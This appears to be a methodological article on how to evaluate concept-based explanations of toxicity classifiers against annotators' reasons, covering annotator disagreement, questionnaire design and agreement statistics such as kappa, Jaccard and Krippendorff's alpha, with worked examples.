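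The paper reports a highly significant chi-square test alongside the 42.6%. The test shows that annotators disagree more often on posts whose final label is "offensive" (67.9%) than on those labelled "hate speech" (50.5%) or "normal" (35.5%). It doesn't show that 42.6% is more than we should expect, given how often annotators use each label. Muhumuza and colleagues think that annotators have different thresholds for hate speech, though they acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate different thresholds from mistakes. The overlapping highlights fit their view, but careless annotators who all highlight the same obvious slur would also produce overlapping highlights.

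### Who disagrees, and about what

Goyal and colleagues tested whether annotators' identities affect their ratings. They recruited three groups of annotators in the United States, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither (the control group). All three groups rated the same 25,500 comments, with five ratings per comment from each group. Two thirds of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

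The table shows each group's odds of giving a more severe rating, relative to the control group. (The paper gives the odds the other way round.) It also shows how often a group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point.

| | Odds, African American group | Odds, LGBTQ group | Gap of a point or more, African American group | Gap of a point or more, LGBTQ group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
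| Toxicity | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The African American group and the control group were about equally likely to label comments as toxic, but the African American group labelled more comments as threats and fewer as insults. A comparison of toxicity labels alone would miss this. Apart from threats, the differences are small, and with so many ratings even a small difference is statistically significant. The difference for threats is large but affects few comments, presumably because threats are rare in the data.

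The percentages in the last two columns need more caution. Toxicity has a four-point scale and the other attributes have three-point scales, so a one-point gap is easier to reach for toxicity. An average of five ratings is also unstable, so even two groups of similar people would differ by a point on some comments. The study has no second control group to show how many.

Beliefs seem to matter more than these group identities. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, and then measured their attitudes. For the five posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower ratings for offensiveness (*r* = −0.51) and racism (*r* = −0.57). Participants who thought that hate speech does serious harm gave higher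 ratings (*r* = 0.45 and 0.53). Both beliefs correlated more strongly with ratings of "racist", which is close to being a reason, than with ratings of "offensive", which is closer to a toxicity label.

Five posts are very few, so Sap and colleagues also collected ratings of 571 posts from 173 people, with six people rating each post. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less toxic. Across the two studies, annotators who were more conservative or scored higher on racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The typical reasons in a dataset therefore depend partly on who signed up to annotate it.

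One possible response is to ask only people from the group that a comment concerns. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did this for reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. They recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, who each labelled 100 texts containing a slur against their own community. The annotators said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted, what kind of reclamation was present, and whether a moderation system should report the text.

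Agreement was low on every question. Chance and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing answers. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The highest value was 0.33, for whether the b-word was derogatory, and the values for the kind of reclamation were between 0.05 and 0.18. Two annotators chose opposite answers for a post that used the b-word and the phrase "a lemonade moment". One thought of Beyoncé, while the other found the post meaningless.

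Some of this disagreement may come from the study's design. Annotators had no training, some found the questions hard to apply, and they saw each text without its author or thread. Chance and colleagues also asked them to imagine first that the author belonged to the targeted group and then that the author didn't. For two of the three slurs, annotators tended to want fewer texts reported when they imagined that the author belonged to the group. Two annotators who agree about the text itself could therefore give different reasons for a label because they imagine different authors.

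Giving annotators more information can increase their agreement. Klu and Sethi had at least ten people judge the toxicity of each of 298 comments, with or without notes on the identity groups mentioned. Agreement rose by about 10% with notes that named the group, and by about 14% with notes that also indicated whether a term was pejorative. But annotators who all follow the same note will agree more even if the note is misleading.

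People who agree on the label can still disagree on the reason. In Kumar and colleagues' main survey, 17,280 people rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Even when everyone called a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether, for example, it was a threat or an insult.

In the ToxiREX data, annotators agreed more on whether a comment was potentially toxic than on the category of its implication. Schouten and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators. Averaged over the six languages, it was 0.42 for potential toxicity and 0.24 for the category. In English, kappa for the category was only 0.06. The category figures are imprecise because they cover only comments in which all three annotators had found a toxic implication, between 19 and 62 per language.

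Kappa can also be low when annotators give similar answers. In Dutch, annotators marked 169 of 193 implications as negative, yet kappa for this question was −0.05. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and when nearly every answer is "negative", two people would usually agree by chance. A few disagreements are then enough to bring kappa down to about zero.

Schouten and colleagues examined annotators' disagreements on 47 English comments to find out how many were real. Before corrections, all three annotators chose the same answer for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. For many of the remaining comments, Schouten and colleagues decided that the different answers were all correct. For example, one commenter strongly doubted that an earthquake was God's punishment for Turkey's turn away from secularism, but hoped that Turkish people would believe it was. One annotator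 described the comment's implication as harm coming to Muslim Turks, and the other two described it as bad behaviour by President Erdoğan or his government. After correcting errors and accepting such cases, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

This result is encouraging, but the conditions favoured agreement. The annotators were experts who judged their own disagreements after seeing one another's answers, and they had already agreed on whether each of the 47 comments was toxic. The result still suggests that annotators accept reasons beyond the ones they give.

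### The human ceiling

If annotators often give different reasons, no explanation can match all of them, so perfect agreement is the wrong target. Researchers instead compare a model's agreement with annotators to the **human ceiling**, which is the agreement that one annotator reaches with the others.

For the comment about Amira, we can measure agreement between each pair of annotators by dividing the number of concepts both ticked by the number that at least one ticked. Annotators 1 and 2 have no concept in common, so they score 0. Annotator 3 shares one concept with each of the others, out of two ticked by the pair, so both of these pairs score 0.5. The average of the three scores is 0.33, which is the human ceiling for this comment.

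The classifier's explanation cites "identity attack" and "threat". It scores 0.5 with Annotator 1, 0 with Annotator 2 and 0.33 with Annotator 3. The average of 0.28 is well below 1 but close to the 0.33 that the annotators score with each other. In practice, researchers would average over many comments.

An explanation can score above the human ceiling. One that cited "identity attack" and "insult" would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.67 on average, which is twice the ceiling. It scores so high because it includes every reason that any annotator ticked, which only one of the three annotators did. A model can therefore exceed the ceiling by learning which reasons are popular.

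The comparison is also fair only if researchers score the model and the annotators against the same reference. If they compare an explanation with the majority of five annotators, but each annotator with the majority of the other four, the human ceiling may be too low, because four people can tie and their majority is less stable. An annotator's own answers should never be part of her reference, because that would make the ceiling too high.

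A low ceiling may also result from a bad questionnaire. If annotators hardly agree because the definitions overlap or because they can give only one reason each, an explanation that reaches the ceiling hasn't achieved much. If researchers count different but compatible answers as agreement, as Schouten and colleagues did in their review, they have to score the explanation by the same rule.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

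Even perfect agreement among annotators wouldn't prove that the reasons they gave had led to their labels. The classic source for this doubt is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The explanations they give may be rationalisations, plausible reasons they construct afterwards.

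An annotator might call the comment about Amira toxic because its sarcastic tone annoyed her, then tick "identity attack" on a list of categories because it fits. She wouldn't be lying, and the category may be correct, but the tick would be a justification for her label rather than its cause. Sap and colleagues found that people's ratings were related to their attitudes to race and free speech, which points to influences of this kind. A form with categories for insults and threats doesn't record these attitudes, and few annotators would volunteer them.

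Researchers can use rationalisations to judge whether an explanation is plausible, because they show which reasons people find acceptable. Rationalisations are less useful for finding out whether a classifier and an annotator reach their labels in the same way.

### Inferring reasons from labels

Oesterling and colleagues avoid the problem by using Annotator Policy Models to infer each annotator's reasons from how they label many texts, rather than asking for the reasons. The models predict whether an annotator will call a text safe or unsafe, a broader judgement than toxicity that also covers topics such as weapons and drugs.

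Each Annotator Policy Model is a small concept bottleneck model. To build the list of concepts, Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out safety-relevant words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers. They removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. They then used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to select the concepts present in each text, about ten on average.

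The concepts are meant to be facts about a text, such as a mention of a weapon, and every annotator's model uses the same ones. Differences between the models should then reflect how annotators weigh these facts. One version of the model calculates

P(unsafe) = sigmoid(*b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₄₈₃*c*₄₈₃)

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if concept *j* is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights *w*ⱼ are specific to the annotator and can't be negative, so a concept can make a text seem more unsafe but never less. Suppose *b* is −2, "weapon" has a weight of 1.5 and "instructions" has a weight of 1.2. A text with only "weapon" gets a probability of 0.38, and one with both gets 0.67. Another version learns rules instead, such as "unsafe if the text contains both *weapon* and *instructions*, or if it contains *drug dealing*".

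Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. On the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, the policy models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of each annotator's labels. The abstract gives the accuracy as over 80%, which is roughly true for three of the five annotators. The rule-based version identified only 47% to 78% of the texts each annotator had labelled unsafe.

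The model built for an annotator usually predicted that annotator's labels no better than another annotator's labels did, because any two of the five annotators gave the same label to about 80–90% of the texts. A small difference between two policy models may therefore come from errors in the models.

Large differences are easier to detect. Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another. As expected, the model for the first set relied on concepts related to drugs, and the model for the second on concepts related to weapons.

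In a further test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a policy model had relied on. If these concepts mattered, the annotator should now call the text safe. The annotator's new label matched the policy model's prediction for most edited texts. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the models capture causes and not just correlations. That conclusion is a little strong, because an edit that makes a text milder overall could change the label even if the policy model had picked the wrong concept. Some edits only added a disclaimer.

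They then applied the method to human annotators, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 annotators each rated 350 conversations with a chatbot. This dataset needed a new list of concepts, including some that describe what the user or the chatbot does. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but the policy models showed that some called conversations unsafe because of what the user had written. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

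An ordinary form could easily have hidden the first of these patterns, since an annotator would tick the same "bias" box whether the reason was the user's message or the response. The same confusion could arise when people label a reply in a heated comment thread.

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups of annotators. In one conversation, the user claimed the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The models for the two groups differed accordingly. Oesterling and colleagues warn against treating such patterns as causal or using them to predict what an individual will think.

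The evidence for the method is weaker for people than for language models. The editing test used only language models, and the paper's main text gives no accuracy figures for individual DICES annotators. A policy model can identify only reasons that are on its list, and different rules can fit the same labels equally well. Because weights can't be negative, a mitigating fact such as "the author is quoting someone" can't lower the score. It has to be represented by its opposite, such as "the author speaks for themselves". That would be a serious restriction for reclaimed slurs and comments that criticise abuse.

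Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why, and suggest also collecting annotators' own explanations. Researchers could then compare these explanations with the models. If Annotator 1 regularly ticked "identity attack" but her policy model relied on foreign names, researchers would have some reason to doubt her ticks, but just as much to doubt the model, since foreign names and stereotypes may often occur in the same comments. To find out which was right, they could change the names, leave the stereotypes in place, and ask her to label the comments again.

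## Questionnaires that ask people to judge a model's concepts

Researchers typically show people a text, its label and the concepts an explanation cites, and ask whether the concepts are relevant, complete or helpful. Participants who see the comment about Amira with the concepts "identity attack" and "threat" would probably call "identity attack" relevant and "threat" irrelevant. They might call the list incomplete because it leaves out "insult". Whether they find it helpful depends on what they need it for. A moderator might need only "identity attack" to decide whether the comment breaks the rules, but the person who wrote the comment would still not know which words to change.

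### Relevance ratings

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues collected relevance ratings for SCBM, their concept bottleneck model that uses adjectives as concepts. They sent a questionnaire to 21 colleagues at their institution who had not worked on the project, and 15 completed it. The texts came from CONAN, a dataset of replies to hate speech. SCBM classified each reply by its strategy, so the labels are types of counter speech, not toxicity.

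The questionnaire had three versions with eight replies each, two for each of four strategies. Participants saw the hateful post, the reply, the strategy SCBM predicted, and the five adjectives that mattered most to the prediction according to SCBM. They marked each adjective as relevant, maybe relevant or irrelevant, which produced 600 ratings.

| Strategy | Relevant | Maybe relevant | Irrelevant |
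|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 62.0% | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Denouncing | 51.3% | 36.7% | 12.0% |
| Humour | 30.0% | 27.3% | 42.7% |
| Question | 24.7% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| All | 42.0% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

The paper describes the 252 "relevant" ratings as a majority, but they make up only 42% of all ratings. It also reports a figure of 72%, which counts "maybe relevant" as a success. Each participant judged eight replies, for a total of 120 sets of five adjectives. Participants found no adjective relevant in 16 of these sets, and at least four relevant in only 14.

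Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are generally meaningful, even to people with no background in the field. This seems fair for "facts" and "denouncing" but not for "humour" and "question", where "irrelevant" was the most common rating. Adjectives may be a poor way to explain why a reply is a question, because one like "sceptical" could describe a statement just as well. Some of the predicted strategies may also have been wrong, since SCBM's F1 score on CONAN was only 0.63.

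It's also hard to say whether 42% is a good result, because every adjective on the form came from SCBM's explanation. Most replies to hate speech disagree with something, so participants might have called "refuting" relevant to many of those replies even if the researchers had picked the adjective at random.

### Helpfulness when the model is wrong

Yu and colleagues asked more specific questions about LACOAT, which explains a label with a cluster of training examples and a summary written by ChatGPT. Four annotators judged explanations for 50 texts. The paper doesn't name the task, but the texts were probably not toxic comments, because the sample explanations it refers to come from film reviews and part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on).

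The model had labelled 28 of the texts correctly and 22 incorrectly. The table shows how many texts received each answer after Yu and colleagues combined the annotators' responses, using the majority answer for yes/no questions and the average for the others.

| Question (paraphrased) | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any relation between the text and the cluster? | 28 yes, 0 no | 20 yes, 2 no | 0.35 |
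| Does the cluster help you understand the model's label? | 27 helps, 1 neutral, 0 hinders | 17 helps, 5 neutral, 0 hinders | 0.41 |
| Does the summary help you understand the model's label? | 16 helps, 10 neutral, 2 hinders | 1 helps, 19 neutral, 2 hinders | 0.61 |
| Does the summary describe the cluster accurately? | 17 yes, 11 no | 5 yes, 17 no | 0.47 |
| Is the summary relevant to the task? | 17 yes, 11 no | 6 yes, 16 no | 0.80 |

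Agreement between the annotators themselves was probably lower than the fairly high kappa values, which measure how well each annotator agreed with a combined answer that included their own response.

Annotators found the summaries helpful for 16 of the 28 correct labels but only one of the 22 wrong ones. The problem is more likely to be the summaries themselves than annotators marking down any explanation for a label they disagreed with, because the same annotators found the clusters helpful for 17 of the 22 wrong labels. They considered only five of the 22 summaries for those labels accurate.

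According to Yu and colleagues, ChatGPT's summaries for wrong labels mostly said that the text and the cluster had nothing in common. They also report that most annotators considered this a hindrance, although the combined answer was "neutral" for 19 of the 22 texts. Averaging could explain part of the difference, because two votes for "hinders" and one for "helps" average closest to "neutral".

If the same is true of toxicity classifiers, these summaries would be least useful to people with good grounds for an appeal. A summary that reports no connection could still warn a moderator that the label may be wrong, as Yu and colleagues suggest, but a helpfulness rating would reflect little of that benefit.

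The high proportion of wrong labels made this finding possible. The models in the paper were right more than 90% of the time on these tasks, so a random sample of 50 texts would have contained fewer than five mistakes on average. The researchers presumably chose extra misclassified texts on purpose.

### Choosing between explanations

Ratings depend on how strict each participant is. Researchers can partly avoid this by asking which of several explanations is best.

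Yu and colleagues compared LACOAT with integrated gradients, used here to highlight important words, and with COCKATIEL, another concept-based method. Four annotators saw 100 texts with the correct label, the model's label and all three explanations. They ranked each explanation from 1 (very useful) to 3 (not useful) and could give ties. Individual annotators ranked LACOAT at least as high as both alternatives for 72% to 87% of the texts. The figure was 89% when the annotators' ranks were averaged.

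The ties make these numbers hard to interpret. If an annotator ranked all three methods equally every time, LACOAT would score 100%, but so would the other two. We would need the other methods' scores under the same rule to know how far ahead LACOAT was. Annotators also saw LACOAT's output for three layers of the model and the other methods' output for only one, so they had more chances to find something useful in LACOAT's output.

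*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) is closer to toxicity labelling because it used explanations of posts from HateXplain. Each explanation was a few sentences of text rather than a list of concepts. Fourteen crowdworkers saw pairs of explanations in random order, one written by a version of T5 and the other by a version of Llama, and chose the one they preferred based on clarity, reasoning and alignment.

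Llama won 200 of the 342 comparisons (58%), and Nghiem and colleagues describe its explanations as superior. But most of its lead comes from posts labelled "normal", where it won 73 to 25. It won 64 to 63 for "offensive" posts and 63 to 54 for "hate speech", differences that could easily be due to chance. The crowdworkers preferred Llama's explanations of why a post is harmless, but had no clear preference between the two models' reasons for calling a post toxic.

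Both models received the correct label and had to explain it. Nghiem and colleagues left out 42 posts for which the models' labels still didn't match. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant the crowdworkers never judged an explanation of a wrong label. And since they could only choose between two explanations, we don't know whether they thought either was good.

### How many concepts people can handle

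The number of concepts in an explanation affects how well people can judge it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with 125 crowdworkers and a model that classifies images of places. In one example, the explanation for "bedroom" adds up positive and negative scores for 37 concepts, including "bed", "sofa" and "telephone".

Participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts in an image when given eight concepts, but only 56.8% when given 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend this as an upper limit. That limit seems generous, since participants missed more than 40% of the concepts when given 32.

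The limit may be lower still for toxicity, because it's harder to decide whether a comment is "passive-aggressive" than to see whether a picture contains a lamp. The five Civil Comments concepts are manageable, but SCBM's list of well over 100 adjectives isn't, and its questionnaire sensibly showed only five at a time. However, if participants say that an important adjective is missing, it may have been sixth on the list and so not shown to them.

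Ramaswamy and colleagues also had participants predict the model's output, a form of forward simulation. Participants were right 64.8% of the time with explanations that used eight concepts and 60.0% with explanations that used example images. Results varied widely between participants, so this small difference is weak evidence that concepts helped more. Ratings alone could have hidden this, because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their predictions.

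### Anchoring on the concepts shown

Participants look for the concepts they see on a form. Someone who had not found the comment about Amira threatening may read the word "threat" and start to wonder whether the comment implies that Amira should lose her job. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given.

Researchers can collect participants' own reasons before showing them any concepts, so that the concepts don't influence the reasons. Writing reasons first may still affect the later ratings, because participants may favour concepts that resemble what they wrote. To measure this effect, researchers could have half of the participants rate the concepts without giving reasons first, then compare the two groups' ratings.

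Researchers can mix the cited concepts with randomly chosen ones that the explanation didn't cite, without telling participants which are which. Suppose participants accept 72% of the cited concepts. If they also accept 60% of the random concepts, the explanation is only 12 percentage points better than chance. If they accept 20% of the random concepts, it is 52 points better.

An extra concept such as "sexually explicit" mainly tests whether participants are paying attention, because almost everyone would reject it for the comment about Amira. Concepts from the explanation of another toxic comment are a harder test, because they are plausible reasons for a toxic label in general. Some will also apply to the comment being judged, as "insult" would here, so researchers should compare acceptance rates over many comments rather than count every acceptance as a mistake.

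### Agreeing with the label

Participants' ratings of a model's concepts can measure whether they agree with the label more than whether they agree with the reason for it. A participant who considers a comment toxic may accept any concept that sounds bad enough, while one who considers it harmless may reject every reason for a toxic label, even when the concepts describe the comment well.

For example, suppose 90% of the people who find a comment toxic accept "identity attack" as a reason, but only 10% of the others do. If 80 of 100 participants find the comment toxic, 74% will accept the concept. If only 50 find it toxic, 50% will accept the concept, even though the explanation is the same.

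One of LACOAT's toxicity examples shows why this is a problem. A classifier labelled a harmless comment with positive religious language as toxic. The matching cluster contained many insults and slurs, and ChatGPT's summary mentioned religion and culture. Yu and colleagues suspect the classifier had learned to associate religion with toxicity. Most participants would presumably reject "religion and culture" as a reason to call the comment toxic, but an engineer trying to explain the mistake might find it the most useful part of the explanation.

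Researchers should hide the classifier's label until participants have given their own. They can then report results separately for participants who agree with the classifier and those who don't. It also helps to ask whether a concept is present in the comment before asking whether it is a reason to call the comment toxic. A participant could then answer that the comment mentions religion but that this doesn't make it toxic. The sample should include enough comments that the classifier mislabelled to analyse them separately, as LACOAT's did.

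### Leading questions

The first LACOAT question was whether annotators could see "any relation" between the text and the cluster, and the combined answer was yes for 48 of 50 texts. Most pairs of texts about films have some relation, so a more demanding version would show annotators the cluster LACOAT chose next to three others and ask which is closest to the text. Annotators who guessed would then pick LACOAT's choice only 25% of the time.

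The question "Does this help you understand why the model made that prediction?" is leading in another way, because it presupposes that the explanation is correct. Participants can't see inside the model, so they can only report whether the explanation makes sense to them. Researchers would do better to ask that directly and offer as many negative answers as positive ones.

Middle options such as "maybe relevant" help unsure participants, but researchers should decide in advance how to count them. In the SCBM study, the result is either 42% or 72%, depending on this decision. A form with only relevance questions also needs an open question about missing reasons.

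### Small samples

The 600 ratings in the SCBM study come from 15 people who each gave 40. Some people use "relevant" more freely than others, so ratings from the same person aren't independent. If we ignored this, the margin of error for the 42% would be about 4 percentage points. If the share of "relevant" ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points between participants, a figure chosen only for illustration, the margin would be about 11 points. Neither margin accounts for the choice of texts. The questionnaire had three versions, each with two replies per strategy, so the results for "question" rest on at most six replies.

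Researchers need more participants and more texts, and collecting more ratings from each person is a poor substitute. They should also calculate margins of error that account for differences among participants and among texts.

The choice of participants also matters. Colleagues may guess which result the researchers hope for, and they are unlikely to be typical of moderators or users. Sap and colleagues found that people's attitudes to race are related to how they rate racist posts, so a larger sample of similar people could still give a misleading result. For comments like the one about Amira, researchers should include people whose families come from other countries and report their answers separately as well as in the total.

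### A questionnaire for the comment about Amira

The following questionnaire combines most of these remedies. Participants receive definitions of toxicity and each concept, and they can't return to an earlier step.

| Step | What participants see | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The news headline and the comment | Is this comment toxic? (yes, no, unsure) What, if anything, might someone object to in it? (open answer) |
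| 2 | The comment and the five Civil Comments concepts in random order | For each concept: Is it present in the comment? (yes, no, unsure) Would it be a good reason to call this comment toxic? (yes, no, unsure) |
| 3 | The comment, the classifier's label ("toxic") and the concepts its explanation cites ("identity attack" and "threat") | Does either concept not belong here? Is an important reason missing? How well does this explanation make sense of the label, whether or not you agree with it? (very well, fairly well, fairly badly, very badly) |

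Everyone answers the open question in step 1, including participants who don't find the comment toxic, so the meaning of an empty answer is clear. In step 2, the three concepts that the explanation didn't cite serve as the comparison. The list is short, so the researchers don't need to pick comparison concepts at random.

Suppose all three annotators from the earlier example accept "identity attack" and "insult" as good reasons in step 2 and reject the other three concepts. The acceptance rate is then 50% for the two concepts the explanation cited and 33% for the three it left out. The gap is small because the explanation cited "threat", which the annotators rejected, and left out "insult", which they accepted. One comment isn't enough to judge the classifier's explanations, but over several hundred comments the researchers could see which concepts the explanations regularly add to or omit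 from the annotators' reasons.

Researchers should analyse the answers to steps 1 and 2 separately, because Annotator 2's "yes" to "identity attack" shows only that she accepts a reason she didn't give on her own.

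## Computing agreement between cited concepts and annotators' reasons

Researchers who have collected annotators' reasons can compare them directly with the concepts an explanation cites, once both are in the same vocabulary. The choice of statistic also matters, because a model can seem to match annotators better on "insult" than on "threat" by one measure and much worse by another.

### A shared vocabulary

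If annotators have written sentences and SCBM has cited adjectives, coders can assign each sentence and each adjective to a category on the Civil Comments list. For example, "a stereotype about where she comes from" and "xenophobic" have no words in common, but both belong under "identity attack". Those who code the sentences shouldn't see the model's explanation, or they may settle doubtful cases in favour of a match.

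Coders can sort explanations into categories reliably in at least one related task. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied explanations of labels in natural language inference, where people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A trained coder sorted the explanations into eight categories, such as "factual knowledge" and "absence of mention". A second coder also sorted 100 explanations from each of two datasets, and Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for one and 0.79 for the other. However, each explanation could have only one category, which wouldn't suit reasons like Annotator 3's.

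A model may also distinguish "sexist" from "xenophobic" when annotators could only tick "identity attack". The simplest solution is to map the finer concepts to the coarser one, but coarse categories make agreement more likely. If researchers merged "insult" and "identity attack" into "attack on a person or group", all three annotators would count as giving the same reason for the comment about Amira. The classifier's overlap with Annotator 2 would rise from 0 to 0.5, although neither the classifier's output nor the annotator's answer had changed. Researchers should therefore report results for both versions of the list and recalculate the human ceiling for each.

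Some reasons have no counterpart among the model's concepts. For *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), two researchers sorted 532 toxic comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into ten categories plus "Others". The 34 comments they put in "Others" led them to add a category for anger or profanity directed at software, which eventually covered 49 comments. A model limited to the Civil Comments concepts could not cite this reason.

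Leaving out annotators' reasons that fit none of the model's concepts raises the measured agreement. If annotators give 120 reasons and the model cites 81 of them, it covers 68%. If researchers drop 12 reasons that fit none of its concepts, the figure rises to 75%. The 68% figure better measures how fully the explanations cover people's reasons, while the 75% figure shows how well the model does with the concepts it has.

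A model may cite a concept that fits none of the annotators' reason categories, such as "contains a foreign-sounding name". Coders should leave this concept unmatched, because filing it under "identity attack", the nearest category, would count a fault in the classifier as agreement with the annotators.

### Measures for two sets of concepts

Let *A* be the set of concepts the annotators gave for a comment and *M* the set of concepts the explanation cites. Then |*A*| is the number of concepts in *A*, *A* ∩ *M* is the set of concepts in both *A* and *M*, and *A* ∪ *M* is the set of concepts in at least one of them.

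Precision = |*A* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|

Recall = |*A* ∩ *M*| / |*A*|

F1 = 2|*A* ∩ *M*| / (|*A*| + |*M*|)

Jaccard overlap = |*A* ∩ *M*| / |*A* ∪ *M*|

For the comment about Amira, a majority of annotators ticked "identity attack" and "insult", and the explanation cites "identity attack" and "threat". Precision is 0.5 because the majority did not tick "threat", and recall is 0.5 because the explanation omits "insult". F1 is therefore also 0.5, and the Jaccard overlap is 0.33. Jaccard always equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures rank explanations of a single comment in the same order.

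All four measures ignore concepts that neither side cites. Hamming agreement counts these as matches, since it is the share of listed concepts that both sides cite or both leave out. Annotator 2 and the classifier cite no concept in common, but their Hamming agreement is 40% because neither cites "obscene" or "sexually explicit". Adding 100 concepts that neither cites would raise it to 97%.

Menzner and Leidner (2026) say in *Multi-Label Agreement* that whether shared omissions should count as agreement depends on the task. Their example is engineers inspecting an aircraft with a checklist of possible defects, where an unticked box is useful information. When labelling toxicity, an unticked "threat" box is similarly informative if annotators considered every concept, but much less so if they ticked only the first reason that came to mind.

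### "Insult" and "threat" in 100 comments

Researchers can also take one concept at a time and compare its use across many comments. Suppose the annotators' reasons have been merged into one answer per comment, and the annotators and the model agree that 100 comments are toxic. Each side cites "insult" for 80 of them and "threat" for 10.

| | Insult | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both cite it | 66 | 7 |
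| Only the annotators cite it | 14 | 3 |
| Only the model cites it | 14 | 3 |
| Neither cites it | 6 | 87 |
| Raw agreement | 72% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two sides cited "insult" independently, both would cite it for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comments and neither would for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125. For "threat", *p*ₑ is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67.

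Jaccard puts "insult" ahead because it doesn't correct for chance. A model that cited "insult" for 80 comments picked at random would match the annotators on about 64, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.67. The real model matches them on only 66. For "threat", random choice would produce about one match and a Jaccard overlap of 0.05, whereas the model has seven matches. The model is much better at identifying the comments annotators consider threats than the ones they consider insults.

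Precision and kappa are both valid measures. A moderator who sees "insult" in an explanation may just want to know how often annotators would give the same reason. Precision measures this, and it is 83% for "insult" and 70% for "threat". Kappa is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the model can tell insulting comments from other toxic ones.

Raw agreement is the least useful figure for rare concepts. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of toxicity in online discussions of AI, annotators agreed on 97.7% of a general sample of posts. The paper reports raw agreement because toxic posts were so rare in the sample. But two annotators would also agree 97.7% of the time if each called 1.15% of posts toxic and they never chose the same posts.

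Some researchers replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, which usually stays higher when a category is very common or very rare. For a yes/no decision, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" answers. AC1 is 0.59 for "insult" and 0.93 for "threat". A model that cited "insult" for 80 random comments would have an expected AC1 of 0.53, so 0.59 is only slightly better than random citing, though it is far higher than the kappa of 0.125. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance and using others to check how much the result depends on that choice.

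A hundred comments are also too few for precise estimates. By a simple approximation, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.15 to 0.40 for "insult" and from 0.41 to 0.93 for "threat". The data therefore don't show that the model does better than chance on "insult".

### Krippendorff's alpha for whole sets

Kappa for a single concept doesn't show how well complete explanations match. Krippendorff's alpha can compare whole sets from several annotators:

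α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average distance between two sets of reasons for the same comment, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two sets drawn at random from all the comments. Researchers have to choose how to measure distance. If only identical sets count as agreement, "identity attack" is as far from "identity attack, insult" as it is from "threat". This rule is harsh when there are many categories. The GitHub study had 11, which can form 2,048 different sets, and it gives this number as one reason for its alpha of just 0.35.

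One alternative is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap. Another is 1 minus MASI, which multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 for any other overlap. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) uses alpha with MASI because annotators could assign several emotions to each recording. For the comment about Amira, the classifier's Jaccard overlap is 0.5 with Annotator 1, who ticked only "identity attack", and 0.33 with Annotator 3, who ticked "identity attack" and "insult". The MASI similarities are 0.33 and 0.11, a larger reduction for Annotator 3.

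*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) finds that the threshold for acceptable agreement varies greatly with the task and the distance function, so no single value of alpha is good for every task.

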